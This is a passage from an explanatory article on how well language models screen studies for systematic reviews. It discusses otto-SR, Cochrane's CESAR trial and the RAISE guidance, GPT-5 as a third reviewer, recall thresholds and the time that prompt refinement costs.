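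The Cochrane test has the same limit as the gaze review. The median of 0 wrongly excluded studies doesn't count any eligible study that otto-SR, the original authors and the people checking the discrepancies all overlooked. The number of such studies depends on how similar the model's mistakes are to the authors'. The additional studies suggest that otto-SR didn't simply copy the authors' decisions, but both may still have trouble with the same uninformative abstracts.

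To find eligible studies that both otto-SR and the human reviewers missed, experts would also need to examine some records that both excluded. A random sample would have to be very large because eligible studies are rare. Experts could instead look for studies another way, such as by checking the reference lists of the included papers. Joos and colleagues expect this kind of citation search to recover most of the papers that screening wrongly removes. If it does, it would also provide a rough check on recall, although it works less well for studies that nobody has cited.

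Experts can also disagree about a criterion, and someone who knows that a study came from otto-SR may judge it more leniently or more harshly. A good test would be to send the additional studies to the original Cochrane authors, who know best what they meant by their criteria. The additional studies would be mixed with similar ones that otto-SR had rejected, so the authors wouldn't know which ones it had chosen.

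### Judging the process instead

In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Tulane University professor Lizheng Shi argues that a well-documented, transparent process can serve as an acceptable gold standard, which would put less weight on the outcome. People already tolerate some errors in reviews done entirely by humans. However, respondents in the study by Hanegraaf and colleagues wanted automated screening to outperform people before anyone used it in published reviews.

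The practical advantage of Shi's approach is that a team can use it on a new review, which has no list of correct answers. Documentation also helps others find mistakes. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe a system of 15 agents that saves the output of every step and stops at three points for a human decision. When they audited the files from two runs, they found incomplete searches, counts that changed from one agent to the next, and human decisions that the system had not recorded.

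Readers could not tell from the files how many eligible studies the system had missed. Cruz and colleagues have not yet compared its selections with human reviews, and they do not claim that the two are equivalent. A fully documented screener can still miss a fifth of the eligible studies. Documentation lets readers trace a known error, but estimating recall requires a set of studies whose eligibility people have established independently.

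Cochrane's webinar *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*, held in October 2026, introduced the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. It covered performance, responsibility, and what developers should do when they hand a tool over to review teams. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues conclude that reports of good performance rarely come with verifiable safeguards. Christian Cao, who leads the otto-SR project, is one of the co-authors.

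otto-SR itself has drawn criticism for a lack of access. In UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a librarian wrote in July 2025 that it was impossible to assess the tool without being able to use it, even after talking to the developers. They replied with an offer to share a test version once one was available. According to the page, they had still not released the tool publicly in 2026. The librarian also raises concerns about accuracy and transparency, and objects that language models provide answers while hiding the sources. That objection applies less to screening, where the user supplies the citations and can look up every study the system keeps.

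The lack of access is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't run otto-SR on reviews of their own choosing. In 2026, Cruz and colleagues still listed the study as a preprint. Otto-SR's developers have softened some of their claims. In the first abstract, they concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". In a later version, they dropped "autonomously" and "superhuman" and made clear that two people verified the results behind the new meta-analyses. However, they again described the performance as superhuman in the conference abstract of May 2026.

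## Reviews in which people and models screen together

otto-SR screened its Cochrane corpora alone, and people checked the discrepancies afterwards. A team working on a new review can also let people and a model screen side by side, or have the model filter the records first. The choice matters a great deal. A model that reads alongside people can catch studies they overlook, but one that removes records before people see them can only lose studies.

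Cochrane is testing shared screening in the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR), but has published only the protocol. In its mid-September methods report, Cochrane (2026) still expected the findings later in the year, so there were no figures yet for the time saved, the studies missed or any changes in conclusions. A smaller orthopaedic study, published in May 2026, has results for GPT-5 as a third reviewer.

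### Testing tools inside live updates

Many reviewers already use automation without knowing how well it works. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. They often stopped using the tools, and the biggest barrier was knowing too little about how well a tool performed.

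Gerald Gartlehner of Cochrane Austria, who also led the 2020 trial of single and paired readers, leads CESAR, a study of 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews (Gartlehner, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*). It compares people alone, people with an AI tool, and the tool alone on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. In the human-only version, two trained researchers complete each step independently (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*). The CESAR team allocates the tools by block randomisation, which keeps the randomly assigned groups similar in size. With two tools, each would get five to eight reviews.

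The tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane chose from 48 submissions, with five more in reserve. Cochrane scored how well each shortlisted tool followed RAISE, the recommendations on responsible AI use. Nested Knowledge got 8 out of 10 and Laser AI got 6. Laser AI was chosen over otto-SR, which got 7, so other criteria must have counted too. Gartlehner reports no personal financial ties to either tool, but discloses that RTI International, one of the two institutions listed on the slides, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

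When a model screens newly published studies for a live update, it can't have memorised which ones people included. The researchers also measure the total time from the start of a task to a verified result. This includes the time people spend checking, which limits how much time a tool can save. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) reports, based on a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London, that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster but that human oversight is still necessary. For a review to be 20 times faster, all the remaining human work would have to fit into 5% of the original time.

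CESAR will also trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of how certain the evidence is. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls CESAR the first study that aims to quantify these effects. The otto-SR test came close to doing so, but it didn't isolate the effect of missed studies.

The researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to measure stability. This will show random variation between runs, but not changes over longer periods, such as the drop in recall that Shin and colleagues saw after three weeks.

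### When CESAR drops a tool

CESAR's design is based on adaptive platform trials, which tested several COVID-19 treatments against a shared control group and dropped the ineffective ones while the trials were still running. The researchers can remove a tool after an interim analysis and add a new one without restarting the study.

For screening, they stop using a tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. These limits come largely from a survey of users, in which three quarters expected recall above 80% and a quarter expected it above 95%.

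The protocol calls the second limit a "non-inferiority margin", but it is more lenient than the usual kind. In a drug trial, a new treatment counts as non-inferior only if the pessimistic end of the confidence interval is acceptable, whereas CESAR keeps a tool as long as the optimistic end is acceptable. The table shows how many studies a tool could miss and still be kept, calculated with exact confidence intervals.

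| Relevant studies | Most misses allowed | Recall with that many misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 3 | 85% |
| 50 | 6 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |

The leniency makes sense for an interim analysis, because a strict rule would often reject a good tool after a few unlucky misses. But passing the lenient rule does not show that a tool reaches 95%. Updates may also add very few studies, as in the living depression review, where two updates added only three in total.

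Abstract screening has no minimum specificity, so a tool that kept every record would have perfect recall and pass both limits, although the time measurements would show that it was useless.

### GPT-5 as a third reader of full texts

*Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on three orthopaedic topics. Two people and the model independently judged the same 251 full texts. The researchers treated unanimous decisions as correct, and a senior author settled the rest.

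| Topic | Full texts | Eligible studies | Recall (95% interval) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder surgery before the bones stop growing | 35 | 9 | 100% (66–100%) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Elbow fractures in children | 70 | 15 | 93.3% (68–99.8%) | 93.3% | 0.93 |
| Infection after ankle replacement | 146 | 15 | 93.3% (68–99.8%) | 100% | 0.97 |
| All three, pooled | 251 | 39 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.96 |

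The run took the model less than two hours and cost $5.71. The high precision isn't comparable with the figures for abstract screening, because about 16% of these full texts were eligible and the model could read the whole paper.

GPT-5's screening revealed four errors that both people had made. They had included three ineligible studies, one of them because they overlooked that some of its patients were 19 when eligible patients had to be under 18. They had also missed one eligible study on ankle replacement. The model made three errors, wrongly excluding two studies and wrongly including one.

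The two people also disagreed with each other on seven texts, and GPT-5 matched the senior author's decision on all seven. These cases would have gone to the senior author even without the model, so they don't add to the errors it uncovered. If the senior author had settled only those seven, the human team would have found 38 of the 39 eligible studies and included three ineligible ones. GPT-5 alone found 37 and included one ineligible study. Adding the model therefore helped the team find one more eligible study and avoid three mistaken inclusions, but the senior author had to decide another seven cases.

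One of the wrong exclusions may have resulted from a technical fault. GPT-5's stated reason was that it found no information on the patients, treatments, outcomes or study design in the paper. A published comparison of fracture treatments is unlikely to lack all of these, so the software may have failed to extract the text from the PDF. Sending every paper with missing text to a person would catch such cases.

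As in the gaze review, the figures could be too favourable, because nobody checked the exclusions on which all three agreed.

Besides acting as a third reviewer, GPT-5 had screened 4,353 abstracts before the full-text stage and removed all but 251. Vivekanantha and colleagues describe no human check of these exclusions. In the group's earlier test of abstract screening, GPT-5's recall was between 94.1% and 100%. At 94.1% recall, the screening would have lost two or three eligible studies before any person saw them, more than the one study that the model later recovered.

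### The same model in different places

Suppose a single reader finds 87% of the relevant records and a pair finds 97.5%, which are about the rates in the 2020 trial. Suppose also that a model finds 95% of them and keeps 100 of the 1,000 records in the corpus. When people and the model read in parallel, the union rule applies. The two recall columns cover the extremes, one where the misses by people and the model are unrelated and one where they overlap as much as possible.

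| Arrangement | Abstracts people read | Recall, unrelated misses | Recall, overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Two people | 2,000 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| One person, model as second screener | 1,000 | 99.4% | 95.0% |
| Two people, model as third reviewer | 2,000 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Model as first filter, then one person | 100 | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Model as first filter, then two people | 200 | 92.6% | 95.0% |

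As a second screener, the model can catch records that a single reader overlooks. It does half of the reading that two people would otherwise do, and a person still sees every record. In this example, one person and the model do about as well as two people if their misses overlap somewhat, and better if they don't. The gaze review supports the more optimistic column. The review lead and GPT-5.4 missed the same 9 of the 316 known eligible records, which is the number expected if their misses were unrelated. There may be more joint misses, however, because verification was only partial.

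As with two human readers, the person has to decide before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise the result moves towards the right-hand column.

This arrangement is most useful for rapid reviews, in which one person often screens the abstracts alone. In a joint position statement, Flemyng (2025) and co-authors from Cochrane and three other organisations suggest using AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews to reduce the risk of wrongly excluding studies. Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner have published a protocol for testing this idea, which is listed in *Curriculum Vitae Gerald Gartlehner* (Gartlehner, 2026).

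Using a model as a third reviewer protects against errors that both people make. It doesn't reduce the amount people have to read, and it adds some disagreements to resolve, so it suits reviews in which missing a study would have serious consequences. At the full-text stage, it also catches studies that people included by mistake, as the orthopaedic test showed.

Using a model as a first filter saves by far the most reading, but it doesn't catch human errors, and people can't correct its exclusions. Even two careful readers can't raise recall above the model's 95%. Excluding a record only if several models reject it, as Hilkenmeier and colleagues did, makes wrong exclusions less likely but doesn't prevent errors that the models share.

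When the model only ranks the records, people who read the whole list lose nothing and find most of the relevant studies sooner. If they stop early, they exclude the remaining records without checking them. Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 and the screening program ASReview rank the abstracts of several Cochrane reviews. Some of the included studies did not rank highly in either list, so people would still have had to read every abstract.

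An expert can also correct a model while it works, as with InsightAgent, but recall then depends on how much the expert already knows.

### The hours that go into a prompt

None of these arrangements works well with a poor prompt, and improving a prompt takes time. Devani and Fox tested this in *Evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for AI-Assisted Title/Abstract Screening*, presented in November 2026. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen 992 records on cardiovascular disease, of which people had included 98, and then revised the prompts in three cycles. Precision and the number of records kept are calculated from their counts.

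| | GPT-5.5, first attempt | GPT-5.5, after three cycles | Claude, first attempt | Claude, after three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant records missed | 84 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Recall | 14% | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Irrelevant records kept | – | 575 | – | 312 |
| Precision | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| Records kept | – | 667 (67%) | – | 410 (41%) |

GPT-5.5 initially missed 80 relevant records because it classed studies based on patient registries and databases as non-human research, which the criteria excluded. This error accounted for nearly all of its early misses. Claude also had trouble with these studies, but far less often. When the researchers repeated a run, GPT-5.5 gave identical answers while Claude's varied slightly, so consistent answers don't show that a model is applying the criteria correctly.

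Finding the patterns in these errors and rewriting the criteria took about six hours of researcher time. At two records a minute, one person could have screened all 992 records in a little over eight hours. Claude's final version would have let that person skip 582 of them, saving just under five hours. On a corpus this small, the work on the prompts could take more time than it saved a single reader, though the six hours covered both models.

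Refinement saves more time on larger corpora because the work it takes hardly grows with the number of records. At Claude's final exclusion rate, six hours of refinement would break even at about 1,200 records for one reader and 600 for two. Refinement for the living depression review took far longer, an estimated 30 to 40 hours, but GPT-4o then saved people from reading about 8,900 records in the original search, or roughly 74 hours of work for one person.

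Neither estimate includes labelling the records needed to find the errors. Devani and Fox could see all 84 misses because people had already screened the whole corpus. A team starting a new review would have to screen a sample first. About 100 random records from this corpus would contain around ten relevant ones, enough to detect a failure as large as GPT-5.5's. But Claude's first version, which missed 12% of the relevant records overall, would have about a one-in-four chance of missing none of those ten. The researchers also refined and scored the prompts on the same records, so Claude's perfect final recall might not hold on new ones.

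### What Cochrane and RAISE require

*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists four things Cochrane expects of authors who use AI. Authors remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI. They must show that the tool won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, report its use fully, and keep it under human oversight.

Before using a tool, review authors should look at its purpose, the data behind it, its validation, its usability and its documentation. Flemyng lists reasons to reject a tool, such as validation that others can't replicate or performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies. For every LLM-based tool, the current advice is to "proceed with mitigations", meaning authors must either verify the output themselves or validate the tool within their own review.

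According to the RAISE guidance that Cochrane reproduces, verification usually means that a person reads the whole output. When a tool is used as a first filter, that person would have to read every excluded record too, so the tool would no longer save work. A team that wants to leave exclusions unchecked therefore has to rely on validation, which RAISE describes as evaluating the tool within the review and finding that it performs adequately, for example comparably to people.

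Neither Cochrane nor RAISE sets a minimum recall. Flemyng writes that there is no agreement on what is "good enough" and asks teams to set their own threshold in advance. CESAR's limits of 80% and 95% are stopping rules for one study, and a team that adopted 80% as its standard would accept more misses than a single reader typically makes. "Comparable to human performance" could mean either the 87% recall of one reader or the 97.5% of two.

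A single review rarely includes enough studies to show that a tool meets a high standard. Showing that recall is above 95% requires 59 relevant records without a miss, and the 23 Cochrane reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used included about 12 studies each. Teams can enlarge the sample by also counting the records that people passed at the first screening, but they are then measuring agreement with a more lenient decision than final inclusion. Teams can use a pilot to rule out a disastrous prompt much more easily than to prove that a prompt is safe. In a review that guides treatment, this is a good reason to let the model add studies to those people find but not exclude any on its own.

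The reporting rules are more specific. Review authors have to state the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, why its use is justified, how they validated it, its limitations, and any financial or other interest they have in it. In the position statement, Flemyng and colleagues also ask them to share prompts, outputs and code where practical. Review authors should plan all this in the protocol, before they know which studies the model will keep.
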